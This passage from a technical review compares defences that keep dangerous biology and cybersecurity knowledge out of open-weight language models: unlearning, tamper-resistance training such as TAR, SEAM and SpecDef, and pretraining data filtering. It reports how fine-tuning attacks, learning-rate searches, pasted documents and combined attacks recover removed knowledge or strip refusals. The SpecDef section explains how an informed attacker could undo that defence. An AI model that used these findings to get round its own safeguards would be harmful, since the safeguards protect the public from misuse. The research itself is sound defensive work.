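After retraining, a model treated with the best combination scores close to guessing and has lost almost no general knowledge, which none of the 2024 methods achieved. Most of the improvement comes from CIR. MCU does little without it and adds only about three points with it. The biology set had only 144 questions, a fifth of them held out, so three points is about one question. MCU also improved on CIR in two other model families, which makes luck a less likely explanation. In cybersecurity, though, CIR left less recoverable knowledge when combined with an older technique for stabilizing training than when combined with MCU (28.5% against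 31.6%).

Xiao and colleagues also attacked their own method by retraining the altered model to reproduce the original's activations. The held-out score reached only 28.0%. The test is demanding, but anyone who has the original model doesn't need to repair the altered one. They didn't try prompt attacks or quantisation. Quantisation stores the weights at lower precision to save memory, and it can also revive removed knowledge. Many people who download a model quantise it simply to fit it on their own computer.

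In all of these 2025 and 2026 papers, the researchers who developed the method also chose the attacks used to test it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) surveys work through mid-2026 and concludes that none of the families of methods reviewed achieves true forgetting, defined strictly as producing a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget text. A method that falls short of this standard could still be useful if it makes the knowledge hard enough to recover. The newest results give some reason to hope for this, but they need outside testing with stronger attacks.

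### Harmless questions with dangerous words

Unlearning can also degrade answers to harmless questions. RMU's forget loss applies to every token in the forget papers, including words that appear just as often in harmless biology. According to Łucki and colleagues, once the model detects a hazardous context, RMU introduces noise that persists in its activations. A nurse who mentions a dangerous virus while asking how to store its vaccine could therefore get a garbled answer.

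The forget and retain sets share much of their vocabulary. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* cites an analysis of the WMDP papers that found an overlap in single words of 20.8% between the biology sets and 27.5% between the cybersecurity sets. For pairs of adjacent words, the overlap was 5.5% in biology and 12.3% in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity is probably the harder subject because attackers and defenders use the same terms for the same things.

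Estimates of the overall damage vary widely. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU score by only one point in tests by Łucki and colleagues, but it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's by nearly 20 points in tests by Xiao and colleagues. The two groups used different models, retain texts and unlearning strengths. General tests are also too coarse to show damage confined to virology. A developer has to ask harmless questions that contain words from the forget domain to find it.

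Some of the damage from unlearning may go unnoticed. In *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied requests to remove particular people, brands or other entities from a model. Removing one entity also damaged others with similar activations, even when they had no obvious connection in meaning. The model often gave fluent but wrong answers, yet it passed the usual check, which covers only the requested entity.

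They present this as a security threat, since someone could request the removal of one entity to damage another. The threat matters less for weapons knowledge, where the developer chooses what to remove, but the same damage can happen by accident. They propose comparing activations before unlearning to identify the entities at risk, then repairing them afterwards. The developer still has to list in advance what to protect, and for a subject as broad as biology that list would be very long.

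## Training a model to resist harmful fine-tuning

Unlearning changes what a model can answer at release, but most unlearning methods do not directly target how easily the model learns afterwards. Some researchers therefore look for weights from which harmful fine-tuning either progresses very slowly or ruins the model. The model should still work normally before any harmful fine-tuning, and ideally ordinary fine-tuning should work too.

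A defence against harmful fine-tuning only has to withstand attackers with a limited budget, since anyone who can afford a large share of the cost of pretraining could instead train their own model without safeguards. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) gives 500 steps of fine-tuning as an example of a reasonable limit.

### Simulating an attack inside each training step

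Their method is TAR, short for tampering attack resistance. It minimises a loss with another training run nested inside it:

```
λ_TR · E_attack[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)
```

- θ is the weights of the model that the developer will release.
- attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attacker has fine-tuned that model.
- L_TR is low if the attacked model is still bad at the dangerous subject, and E averages it over several kinds of attack.
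- L_retain is low if the model, before any attack, still predicts ordinary text well and its activations on that text have barely moved.
- λ_TR and λ_retain set how much each part counts.

Suppose the magicians have already used unlearning on their chatbot and now apply TAR. One round goes like this:

1. They copy the chatbot and fine-tune the copy on explanations of card tricks for 64 steps.
2. They measure how well the copy now predicts text from a conjuring manual.
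3. They calculate which change to the copy's weights would make it predict that text worse, and apply this change to the original chatbot. This is an approximation, because tracing the effect back through all 64 steps would cost too much.
4. They add a correction from ordinary text, delete the copy and start again.

For weapons knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 such rounds. The choice of L_TR greatly affected the results. When they rewarded the model for maximizing the attacker's loss, it learned to make the loss rise sharply in the first few steps of the attack, but the attack then recovered. They had more success rewarding high entropy, which means the attacked model spreads its predictions over many possible tokens. This eventually held back the simulated attacker at every step.

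They tested Llama 3 8B Instruct with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table shows average accuracy on WMDP after the attacks. It includes RMU for comparison, the unlearning method that replaces activations with noise. Random guessing would give 25% accuracy.

| Subject | No defence | RMU, after attacks | TAR, after attacks | Other knowledge, before and after adding TAR |
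|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

These figures are averages, and an attacker needs only the attack that works best. TAR was less dependable against low-rank fine-tuning and against some learning rates not used in its training (the learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights). It also did much less to preserve refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, trick prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% of the time against the ordinary model.

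### Making harmful learning destroy the model

TAR tries to keep the attacker from learning. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, instead let the attack proceed but make it damage everything else the model can do. Their method, SEAM, works on gradients. A gradient lists how much the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly, and training moves the weights the opposite way. SEAM computes one gradient on harmful examples, g_a, and another on useful ones, g_b, and adds the cosine of the angle between them to the loss:

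```
L_sd = (g_a · g_b) / (‖g_a‖ ‖g_b‖)
```

For example, a model with only two weights might have a harmful-loss gradient g_a of (1, 2) and a useful-loss gradient g_b of (2, 1) before SEAM, giving a cosine of 0.8. An attacker who takes a step of 0.1 against g_a changes the weights by (−0.1, −0.2). This lowers the harmful loss by about 0.5 and the useful loss by about 0.4, so the model gets better at both tasks. If SEAM reverses g_b to (−2, −1), the cosine becomes −0.8 and the same step raises the useful loss by about 0.4, so the model gets worse at ordinary work as the attacker trains it.

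A short attack might not damage the model enough, so SEAM also makes harmful answers less probable from the start, which means the attacker has to train for longer. It trains the model on refusals as well, to keep it stable. When Wang and colleagues removed the cosine term, attacks barely changed the model's general scores, so this term does seem to cause the collapse.

SEAM was tested mainly on Llama 2 7B, against attacks that fine-tuned the model for 250 steps on 1,000 harmful examples. In the most informative test, SEAM trained on seven categories of harmful content and the attacker used seven others. The strongest attack raised the undefended model's harmfulness score from 5% to 78% and left its average on general tests at 49%. With SEAM, the model's harmfulness score fell to zero, but its general average also dropped from 51% to 27%, and on some tests it did little better than guessing.

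The gentlest attack, however, raised the SEAM model's harmfulness to 11.7% and left its score on general tests at 49.7%. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if it scores above 10% for harmfulness and above 30% on general tests, so by their rule the attack succeeded. SEAM still helped, since the undefended model reached 27.1% harmfulness under the same attack. In another test, they mixed harmful examples into ordinary data. When a fifth of the data was harmful, the SEAM model stayed useful and its harmfulness reached 9.5%, just under the 10% limit, compared with 76.6% without SEAM.

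An attacker who knows about SEAM would try to train the model on the harmful task while preserving its other abilities. Wang and colleagues tried a version of this by adding a benign task to the attack, and report that SEAM still worked. They still list such attacks as an open problem, along with models of more than 8 billion weights, which they could not test.

### Slowing all learning by reshaping the weights

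Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, asked what determines how fast any such attack can go. For the fastest standard method that uses only gradients, on a suitably smooth and bowl-shaped loss, this many steps are enough to guarantee a result:

```
steps ≥ √( 2·L·d² / ε ) − 1
```

Here d is the distance from the released weights to the weights the attacker wants, ε is the error the attacker will accept, and L is the curvature, which measures how sharply the gradient can change as the weights move. A developer can't do much about d, because pretrained weights are already close to good solutions for most tasks. Trapping the attacker's training at bad weights doesn't work well either, since such traps are rare and hard to find, and some training methods can escape them. The remaining option is to raise L. Quadrupling L doubles the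 number of steps the attacker needs, and high curvature also forces the attacker to take smaller steps.

Their method for raising L, SpecDef, takes seconds and needs no training. Suppose one layer of a network doubles its input. SpecDef replaces it with a layer that multiplies by 20,000 and another that divides by 10,000, which leaves the output the same. But if fine-tuning changes the second layer's multiplier by 0.001, the output changes by 20 times the input, while the same change to the original layer would barely be noticeable. Fine-tuning therefore breaks the model unless the steps are too small to teach it anything.

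Real layers are matrices, which stretch their input by different amounts, called singular values, in different directions. SpecDef enlarges the 25 largest singular values in a few layers. When it multiplied them by 10,000 in Llama 3.1 8B, every attempt to reteach the model the removed biology knowledge ruined the model. SpecDef also worked on GPT-OSS-20B, the largest model in any of these studies, with a multiplier of 10,000 but not with 1,000.

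### Why an informed attacker can undo it

Rosati and colleagues also proved that this kind of defence has a limit, because an attacker who understands it can spread a large multiplier over several layers. A multiplier of a million becomes 100 in each of three layers, since 100 × 100 × 100 is a million. Spreading it over k layers reduces it to its k-th root, while the model grows only in proportion to k. The developer can always choose a bigger multiplier, but the size of the model the attacker needs rises much more slowly. On a model with 360 million weights, undoing a multiplier of 100,000 meant making the defended model about four times larger, and undoing one of 10 million meant making it about ten times larger. With SpecDef itself, an attacker could also simply merge the added layers back into the originals.

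The theorem assumes that inputs have a limited size and that the parts of the network other than its weight matrices cannot amplify signals without limit, which is roughly true of current language models. It also assumes that the attacker knows what the developer did and has enough memory for the larger model. Most importantly, it covers only defences that work by slowing training down. Rosati and colleagues conclude that security will have to come from something other than slowing training. SEAM may be partly outside the theorem because it relies on damage as well as delay, but that doesn't show that SEAM is secure.

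They still see a use for slower training where nobody is attacking, for example to stop people from removing safeguards by accident.

### What a search over learning rates did to earlier defences

The same paper includes an experiment that matters more for existing methods than the theorem does. Rosati and colleagues took versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that had undergone unlearning or tamper-resistance training and tried to teach them the removed biology at five learning rates. They stopped when a model passed 60% on WMDP-Bio or after about 510 steps. None of the nine such methods they tested held at every rate. The table shows some of them:

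| Method | Before the attack | After the lowest learning rate | Fewest steps to pass 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 61% | 10 |
| Erasure of language memory | 20% | 61% | 20 |
| RMU | 26% | 56% | 23 |
| Circuit breaking | 25% | 60% | 23 |
| TAR | 29% | 31% | 66 |

A tester who tried only the lowest learning rate would have concluded that TAR works almost perfectly. At the other four rates, the TAR model needed three to seven times as many fine-tuning steps as the undefended model, but that was still only 66 to 126 steps. TamperBench searched over settings and found the same weakness in refusals.

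The undefended model's score also rose, from 48% to over 60%, so some of the apparent recovery in the other models is probably new learning. That makes little difference to an attacker who has the material to train on.

### Longer simulated attacks

If TAR fails because its practice attacks are too weak, a developer could simulate stronger ones. TAR runs new attacks for every update, so making them longer soon becomes too expensive. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces a cheaper method, Patcher, which reuses each attack many times. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then trains the original model on refusals with this loss:

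```
½ · L_safe(θ + δ) + ½ · L_safe(θ)
```

The first part trains the model to refuse even with the attacker's change, δ, added to its weights, and the second trains it to refuse without that change. Patcher uses the same δ for 1,000 updates before it simulates a new attack. Its 15,000 updates therefore need 15 simulated attacks, or 4,500 attack steps in total, while simulating a new attack for every update would need 4.5 million. The paper proves that, for small learning rates, reusing δ adds only a small error, while a difference in length between the simulated and real attacks adds a larger one.

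In the main test, the attacker updated all the weights for 2,000 steps, using 200 harmful examples and 800 school mathematics problems. The table shows how often the models then fully complied with harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard set:

| Model | Ordinary safety training | TAR | Patcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 56.0% | 91.2% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.2% | 92.4% | 33.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 90.7% | 80.8% | 56.4% |

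This is progress against a much longer attack than TAR's developers used. But Patcher's training used harmful examples from the same dataset as the attacker's. When the attack on the smallest model used a different dataset, compliance fell only from 76.1% to 71.4%.

The size of the benefit also depends on which model judges the answers. The figures above are based on judgments by one language model, Qwen3-Max. By its judgments, Patcher cut compliance on the smallest model from 51% to 21%, averaged over three sets of requests. When four other language models judged the same experiment, the initial compliance rates were much lower and Patcher reduced them by only about a quarter, for example from 21.6% to 16.9%. A student who labelled some of the answers by hand agreed fairly well with Qwen3-Max, so its figures may be more accurate, but one person's labels are weak evidence for this.

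### Silencing the pathways that learning uses

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces gradient sealing, which tries to prevent dangerous examples from changing the model. Many neurons in a language model have a gate, which turns a number u into u/(1 + e^−u). The slope of this function determines how strongly a training example changes the weights that feed the gate. The slope is 0.93 at u = 1 and about −0.012 at u = −6, so the same example has roughly a seventy-fifth of the effect at u = −6.

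To find the right gates, the developer briefly trains a throwaway copy on the forbidden subject and notes which values of u rise most. The developer then returns to the original model and trains it with an extra penalty on those gates:

```
L_seal = average of max(0, u − τ)²
```

If the threshold τ is −6, a gate at −4 has a penalty of 4, and a gate at −7 has none. The full loss also suppresses answers on the forbidden subject and protects everything else.

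In practice, the seal is partial. In one model with 2 billion weights, it reduced the average slope at the chosen gates by about 24% on forbidden text and by 11% on text the developer wanted to protect.

The results are modest. Li and colleagues attacked Zephyr-7B with 150 updates on biology papers not used in the defence. Near the end of the attack, the sealed model scored 34.1% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 65.4% for the undefended model and 34.8% for RMU. In cybersecurity it scored 30.2%, less than a point below the best rival. RMU's low biology score suggests that the attack was mild. Rosati and colleagues raised an RMU-defended model above 60% in 23 steps, although they used a different base model.

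The defence's limits were clearest in the largest model in the study, Qwen3.5 9B. The attacker taught this model new facts about invented authors. When the defence training had used exactly the same facts, the model could later reproduce 45% of them, compared with 91% for the undefended model. When the defence training had used other facts about the same authors, the defended model learned as much as the undefended one (93% against 91%). The second result is the one that matters, because a developer can't know which documents an attacker will choose.

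In *Gradient Immunity*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) block gradients more completely by inserting a fixed layer near the end of the network. The layer lets harmful text through in the forward direction but stops its gradient from reaching the earlier layers, and an adapter after it restores the model's normal output. In six combinations of models and datasets, fine-tuning on harmful examples left attack success close to its original level. But they assume that the attacker has about 100 harmful examples and one GPU, and can't delete, bypass or retrain the inserted layer. The last assumption could hold if a provider encrypts the layer or keeps it on its own servers, but anyone with ordinary open weights can remove it.

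### Why resistance to one attack may not carry over

Training against a simulated attack changes how the model responds along the path that attack takes through the model's possible weight settings. A model has billions of weights, so a great many paths lead from the same starting point. An attacker can take a new one by changing the data, the loss, the learning rate or the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates).

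The Patcher paper tests several such changes. Average compliance ranged from 4.0% to 44.9% depending on the optimiser, and low-rank fine-tuning at a higher learning rate raised it above 60%. Another attack was designed to make harmful answers more likely and refusals less likely at the same time, whereas the attacks simulated in Patcher's training only made harmful answers more likely. Under this attack, compliance passed 40%, and the probability of refusals fell sharply after 500 steps. Patcher's theory doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes that the real attack uses the same data and learning rate as the simulated one.

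Developers can add each new attack they find to the training. Tamirisa and colleagues did this while building TAR, and their 26 test attacks include some that had broken earlier versions. They also showed that they could repair a specific weakness after finding it. But reusing attacks that shaped the defense makes the final test less independent than it looks. The method also works only before release, because if an attacker finds a new attack later, nobody can repair the copy they already have.

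### The price in permitted work

| Defence | General abilities | Added training cost | Ordinary fine-tuning afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | Other knowledge down 10.6 points on average | 2.5 times the time of ordinary safety training | – |
| SEAM | Average score down 0.8 points | 3.1 times the time of SEAM without the cosine term | About as good as before |
| SpecDef | Changes of about a point | Seconds | Blocked |
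| Patcher | – | 1.6 to 2.3 times the time of ordinary safety training | Worse with low-rank methods |
| Gradient sealing | At least 95% kept | – | About as good as before |

TAR uses a lot of memory and can make a model worse at conversation. When Patcher's developers ran it, it needed twice the memory of ordinary safety training. The version for refusals lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10, and in tests by Che and colleagues, a model trained with a version for biology could barely hold a conversation.

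SEAM has much smaller drawbacks in use. Wang and colleagues also found that it reduced false refusals from 24% to 16%. Training takes longer because of the cosine term, which adjusts the angle between two gradients. Doing this exactly would require second derivatives for billions of weights, so SEAM estimates them by recomputing both gradients at slightly shifted weights.

Patcher's drawbacks affect people who adapt the model for ordinary purposes. After the main test's fine-tuning, which included mathematics problems, the Patcher model solved 29.6% of new problems if the training updated all the weights, but only 17% to 20% with low-rank adaptation. Its developers suspect that training a model to resist small changes to its weights also makes it resist the small changes that low-rank methods make. A hospital with one GPU may have to use these methods, so the problem would affect it more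 than an attacker with many GPUs. SpecDef would stop the hospital from adapting the model at all, which removes one of the main reasons for releasing the weights.

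## Filtering dangerous documents out of the training data

If a developer removes dangerous text before pretraining, the model never learns it, so there should be nothing to erase or defend afterwards. But the developer must choose what to remove before training starts, and can fully undo a bad choice only by pretraining again.

Much of the public evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance*, an August 2025 paper by O'Brien and colleagues. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, under a computing contract worth $476,000. The models differed only in the text removed from their training data, so differences in their knowledge are probably due to the filtering.

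### A word list and a classifier

Suppose the magicians want to remove every explanation of a card trick from hundreds of millions of web pages. Running an AI model on every page would be slow, so they start with a list of terms magicians use, such as "palm", "deck" and "double lift". A simple program sets aside any page that contains at least two of them. This will catch magic manuals, but also an advertisement for a holiday home with a palm tree and a deck. A classifier then checks only the pages set aside and restores those, like the advertisement, that don't explain card tricks.

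O'Brien and colleagues built a filter like this for the biology that WMDP-Bio tests. They used the language model Llama 3.3 70B to extract technical terms from 15,231 papers in the WMDP forget set and then confirm that each term was relevant to biological risk. They dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. Some are specific, such as the names of virus families, but others, such as "bioinformatics", appear in a lot of harmless work.

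The classifier was a small language model fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents. The expert-labelled examples were nearly all scientific papers, but the same knowledge might appear on the web in a lecture or a news article. The researchers therefore used one Llama model to rewrite papers in other forms and another to label about 75,000 web pages. They set a very cautious threshold, so the classifier removed a document if any part scored above about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

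The main comparison used two filters. The "strong" filter used only the word list. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents (about 35 million of 410 million) and 9.36% of the documents from the last part of pretraining, which used better text and more science. The "weak" filter was the same for most of pretraining, but in the last part it used the classifier to restore some documents, so it removed only 4.96%. All the models were trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered ones saw some documents twice.

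Filtering all the data with both the list and the classifier took 0.83% as much computation as training one model. About two-thirds of that was used by Llama to rewrite and label examples. Producing those examples would not need more computation for a much larger model, so filtering could take a smaller percentage of the computation used for training.

### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well a filter sorts documents. Precision is the share of flagged documents that belong to the forget domain, and recall is the share of the forget domain's documents that the filter flags.

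In a test that included web pages, the word list had a precision of 44% and a recall of 98%. About 36% of the test documents belonged to the forget domain. For 1,000 such documents, the results would look like this:

| | In the forget domain | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 350 | 444 | 794 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 200 | 206 |
| Total | 356 | 644 | 1,000 |

Precision is 350 / 794, or 44%, and recall is 350 / 356, or 98%. The list misses only six dangerous documents, but it flags more harmless documents than dangerous ones. O'Brien and colleagues preferred flagging too many documents to flagging too few, because a model could learn something dangerous from a missed document, while removing one more harmless page usually does little harm to the model.

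These percentages don't apply to the web as a whole. The web pages in the test were ones the word list had already flagged, which lowers the precision. The test also couldn't reveal web pages the list had missed, so the 98% applies mostly to scientific papers and Llama's rewritten versions of them. A blog post that explained a dangerous technique in everyday words might contain none of the listed terms.

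In the real pretraining data, the list flagged 84 of every 1,000 documents. A less cautious filter, which removed a flagged document only if a classifier scored some part of it above 0.5, removed about 9 in 1,000. If the classifier is roughly accurate, around nine in ten of the documents that the strong filter removed were harmless. O'Brien and colleagues released a model trained with the less cautious filter but left it out of their main tests, so it is unclear how much of the benefit remains when a filter removes so much less.

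### What the filtered models knew

The table shows scores on the two stricter versions of WMDP-Bio, where random guessing would give 25%. The general average covers MMLU (a broad test of knowledge) and three tests of common sense and reading.

| Filter | WMDP-Bio without easy guesses | WMDP-Bio, answers scored separately | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
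| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| List and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

Filtering reduced the models' scores to about chance when they couldn't compare the answer options. When they could, they still scored about 10 points above chance. They may have kept some of the knowledge or just been good at eliminating wrong answers.

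The researchers also checked whether the filtered models did badly only because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions. They trained the unfiltered model and the one with the weak filter further on nearly 99,000 documents of such questions, excluding any that the word list flagged. Both models gained about two points and the gap between them stayed the same, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the gap.

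Filtering seems to do very little harm to the model's general knowledge. Nearly all of the apparent improvement from the weak filter comes from one test, which asks for the last word of a passage. Scores on that test also rose by 8 to 10 points after the extra multiple-choice training, so things that have little to do with biology can easily change them.

The filter's effect on knowledge of harmless biology is harder to judge. O'Brien and colleagues tested this separately and found only minor effects, but they left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap so much with WMDP-Bio. A filter this broad would be most likely to do damage in those subjects, so the published scores might not reflect a loss in, for example, how well these models can explain viral reproduction to a medical student.

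The models were also weak for their time. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered one passed 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test, while other open models of similar size scored 61% to 72%. Filtering may work better in larger models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues found in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) that filtering had a greater effect on the removed subjects as model size increased from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Rathi and Radford found a similar trend in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) when they removed individual tokens instead of whole documents.

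### Fine-tuning the filtered models

Filtering did best in the tests that unlearning tends to fail. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary encyclopaedia articles, and the filtered models' WMDP-Bio scores did not rise. Circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous text, quickly stopped working under the same training. A hospital that adapts a filtered model to its radiology reports would therefore be unlikely to restore the missing virology knowledge by accident.

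For harmful fine-tuning, O'Brien and colleagues used the WMDP forget set, the collection of papers used to write the test's questions. The models went through it twice, which took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Two of the four runs updated all the weights and two used LoRA. None of the ten earlier studies they compared this with, all of which attacked models' biology safeguards, had used as many steps or as many different examples.

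O'Brien and colleagues report in their blog post that every model improved by learning from these papers, but that the filtered ones remained "noticeably worse" than the unfiltered model. In his own summary, O'Brien puts them "well below the no-filtering baseline". With circuit breaking, by contrast, the score returned to the unfiltered level after only a little fine-tuning.

The original paper says that filtering resists "up to 10,000 steps", which could be taken to mean that it fails at that point. A later paper, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), states that recovering the lost performance takes up to 10,000 steps and would cost less than $100. But the original runs ended because the models had trained on all the papers twice, and they still had not fully recovered. The estimate of under $100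 is therefore the price of the attack that was run, and nobody knows what a full recovery would cost.

The attack also used a single learning rate, although the researchers say they did their best to tune their attacks. In the tests by Rosati and colleagues described earlier, the tamper-resistance method TAR resisted attacks at the lowest learning rate but failed at higher ones. Trying more learning rates might also produce a stronger attack on filtering.

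### Whether data or computing power is the obstacle

The attack used about one token for every 1,800 in pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one run updating all the weights takes about 10 hours on a single high-end chip and costs about $50 at current prices. A run ten times longer would cost about $500, so the cost of computing power will not stop many attackers. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands.

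Some researchers argue that an attacker's main obstacle is getting good data. Creating the WMDP tests and collections of papers cost over $200,000, and a collection of more dangerous material might be harder to assemble. But that sum also paid for experts to write thousands of exam questions, which an attacker doesn't need, and the papers came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research. The difficulty of getting data is a much better barrier when the dangerous details are unpublished or scattered than when an attacker can download them.

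Maiwald and colleagues tested a case where the data is easy to get. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as chatbots learn from text. Biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The researchers removed viral proteins and their close relatives from the training data of models with up to 3 billion weights. The larger models became clearly worse at viral proteins and hardly changed on others.

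Fine-tuning on the removed sequences then restored nearly all of the lost performance. For the largest model, recovering its ability to predict viral sequences took 12 to 20 hours on one chip and cost $47 to $79. Most of the relevant sequences are public, so an attacker could easily find them. Being able to predict viral sequences is far from being able to design a dangerous virus, and Maiwald and colleagues did not try to measure that risk. But the result shows that filtering is a weak barrier when anyone can get the missing data.

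Another recent result suggests that filtering is even weaker. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data of a model with about a billion weights. Training the model on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers was then enough for it to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues used about 3,000 times as much text without a full recovery.

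The two results measure different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured loss, or how badly a model predicts the next token. A model can lower its loss on medical papers just by picking up their vocabulary and style, but it needs particular facts to answer exam questions. In the magicians' case, a chatbot might learn to write like a magic manual from a few pages and still explain every trick incorrectly. A claim that filtering "resists" some amount of fine-tuning therefore means little unless we know how recovery was measured.

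### Anthropic's 33% reduction

Anthropic published its own filtering experiment in the same month as *Deep Ignorance*. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with and without text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It reports that filtering out this text reduced performance on harmful questions from WMDP by 33% relative to chance.

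The accuracy itself fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing gives 25%, so the researchers counted only the part of each score above that:

```
share of performance kept = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25)
                          = 5.8 / 8.7
                          ≈ 0.67
```

Filtering reduced the model's advantage over guessing by about 33%, but that is a difference of only 29 questions on a 1,000-question exam. A guesser would get about 250 right, the unfiltered model 337 and the filtered model 308.

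Subtracting the 25% that a model would score by guessing is reasonable, but it makes a small change look large when the original model barely beats guessing. By the same calculation, the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* reduced performance on the full WMDP-Bio test by 46%, but that reflected a 13-point drop in the score, from 52.8% to 39.9%. The drop in Anthropic's experiment is well outside the reported margins of error of 0.4 points, so filtering probably had an effect. The experiment is much weaker evidence of how well filtering would work on a model that knows the subject well.

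The experiment is more informative about how to choose a filter. Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers on documents they generated by having Claude answer harmful and harmless questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions about what counts as harmful, performed best, followed closely by a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples. Sonnet was too expensive to run on all the pretraining data, so they used the small model, and in one version they added Sonnet as a second check.

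Adding that check made the results worse. The model trained on the doubly checked data did slightly better on the harmful questions than one trained without filtering. The researchers suspect this happened because real pretraining documents differ too much from the artificial ones. So developers can't assume that the classifier with the best test score will produce the model that does worst on harmful questions.

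Filtering with the small classifier alone caused no significant drop in scores on harmless tests at the chosen setting. Stricter settings mainly risked lowering scores in chemistry and biology, the harmless subjects closest to the removed text. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning brought the knowledge back, which they listed as future work.

### Dangerous text in the prompt

A filtered model can still use a paper that a user pastes into the prompt or that an agent finds online. This is the main objection to filtering, and it has become more important as more models can search the web.

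To measure the problem, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from summaries of biology papers in the forget set. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the summaries, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the right summary.

Developers can respond by combining filtering with circuit breaking, which also works on dangerous text in the prompt. Models with both defences resisted answering even when the summary contained the answer. The combination also held up better than filtering alone when the prompt included 16 worked examples and when researchers tampered with the models' activations.

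The researchers also reply that someone who can find the dangerous text can read it without a model's help. This is convincing for their own test, because they designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert with the summary. It is less convincing for a capable agent, which could find dozens of papers, explain the technical parts, notice where the papers conflict and turn them into a plan. A novice with a search engine would struggle to do that, so the agent could still be a great help even if it had learned none of the material in advance.

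This weakness can be useful on a hosted model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep dual-use material in a separate database and let the model consult it only for trusted users. A vaccine researcher and a member of the public could then use the same filtered model with access to different documents. The provider would also have to stop untrusted users from supplying the text themselves, for example by filtering their requests.

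With open weights, an attacker can fine-tune the model and also put the dangerous text in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tried this combination, and none of their defences withstood it, including filtering together with circuit breaking. Those two defences cover each other's weaknesses only when an attacker uses one method at a time. The combined attack probably succeeds because fine-tuning undoes the circuit breaking and the prompt then supplies what the filter removed.

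A capable model might also be able to work out the missing knowledge. A commenter on O'Brien's summary argued that general physics and chemistry, together with scattered hints in news and fiction, might be enough to reconstruct it, but added that language models had so far been poor at this kind of invention. They have become much better at reasoning since that exchange in 2025, so the worry is more serious now. Tests on a model with 6.9 billion weights can't show whether a more capable model could do it. Reasoning also has limits here, because much practical biology consists of experimental results that nobody could deduce from a textbook.

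### Teaching the model false information

Giving a model false beliefs about a dangerous subject might work better than leaving it ignorant, since an attacker would have to correct those beliefs first. Earlier work at Anthropic had shown that developers could change a model's beliefs by training it on invented documents. O'Brien and colleagues tried this on the forget domain.

The researchers had Claude rewrite the papers in the WMDP forget set in two ways. One version changed names, numbers and technical terms but would still look plausible to a non-expert. The instructions gave the example of a bacterium that grows in small, square, orange colonies. The other version replaced the dangerous content with a jumble of school-level facts about cells. The researchers then mixed the rewritten papers into the data for the last part of pretraining.

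The false documents didn't work. On multiple-choice questions, the models seemed to learn slightly more slowly from harmful fine-tuning. On other tests, the documents were more likely to raise the filtered models' scores than to lower them.

False documents shouldn't teach a model correct facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents made the models more familiar with biology in general, which helped them exploit patterns in the test. They also think that rewriting each paper separately kept the models from forming a consistent false belief. If one document says the vanished card is up the performer's sleeve, another says it is under the table and a third says there never was a card, the magicians' chatbot has no single false explanation to learn. More carefully coordinated documents might work better, but the researchers would also need a test whose patterns are harder to exploit.

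### Why filtering works less well on bad behaviour

Filtering is much less promising as a way to change how a model behaves. O'Brien and colleagues tested two small models from an earlier project by Maini and colleagues, one of which had been trained on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model resisted harmful fine-tuning only slightly better than the unfiltered one, but it was considerably more susceptible to prompts containing examples of an AI complying with harmful requests.

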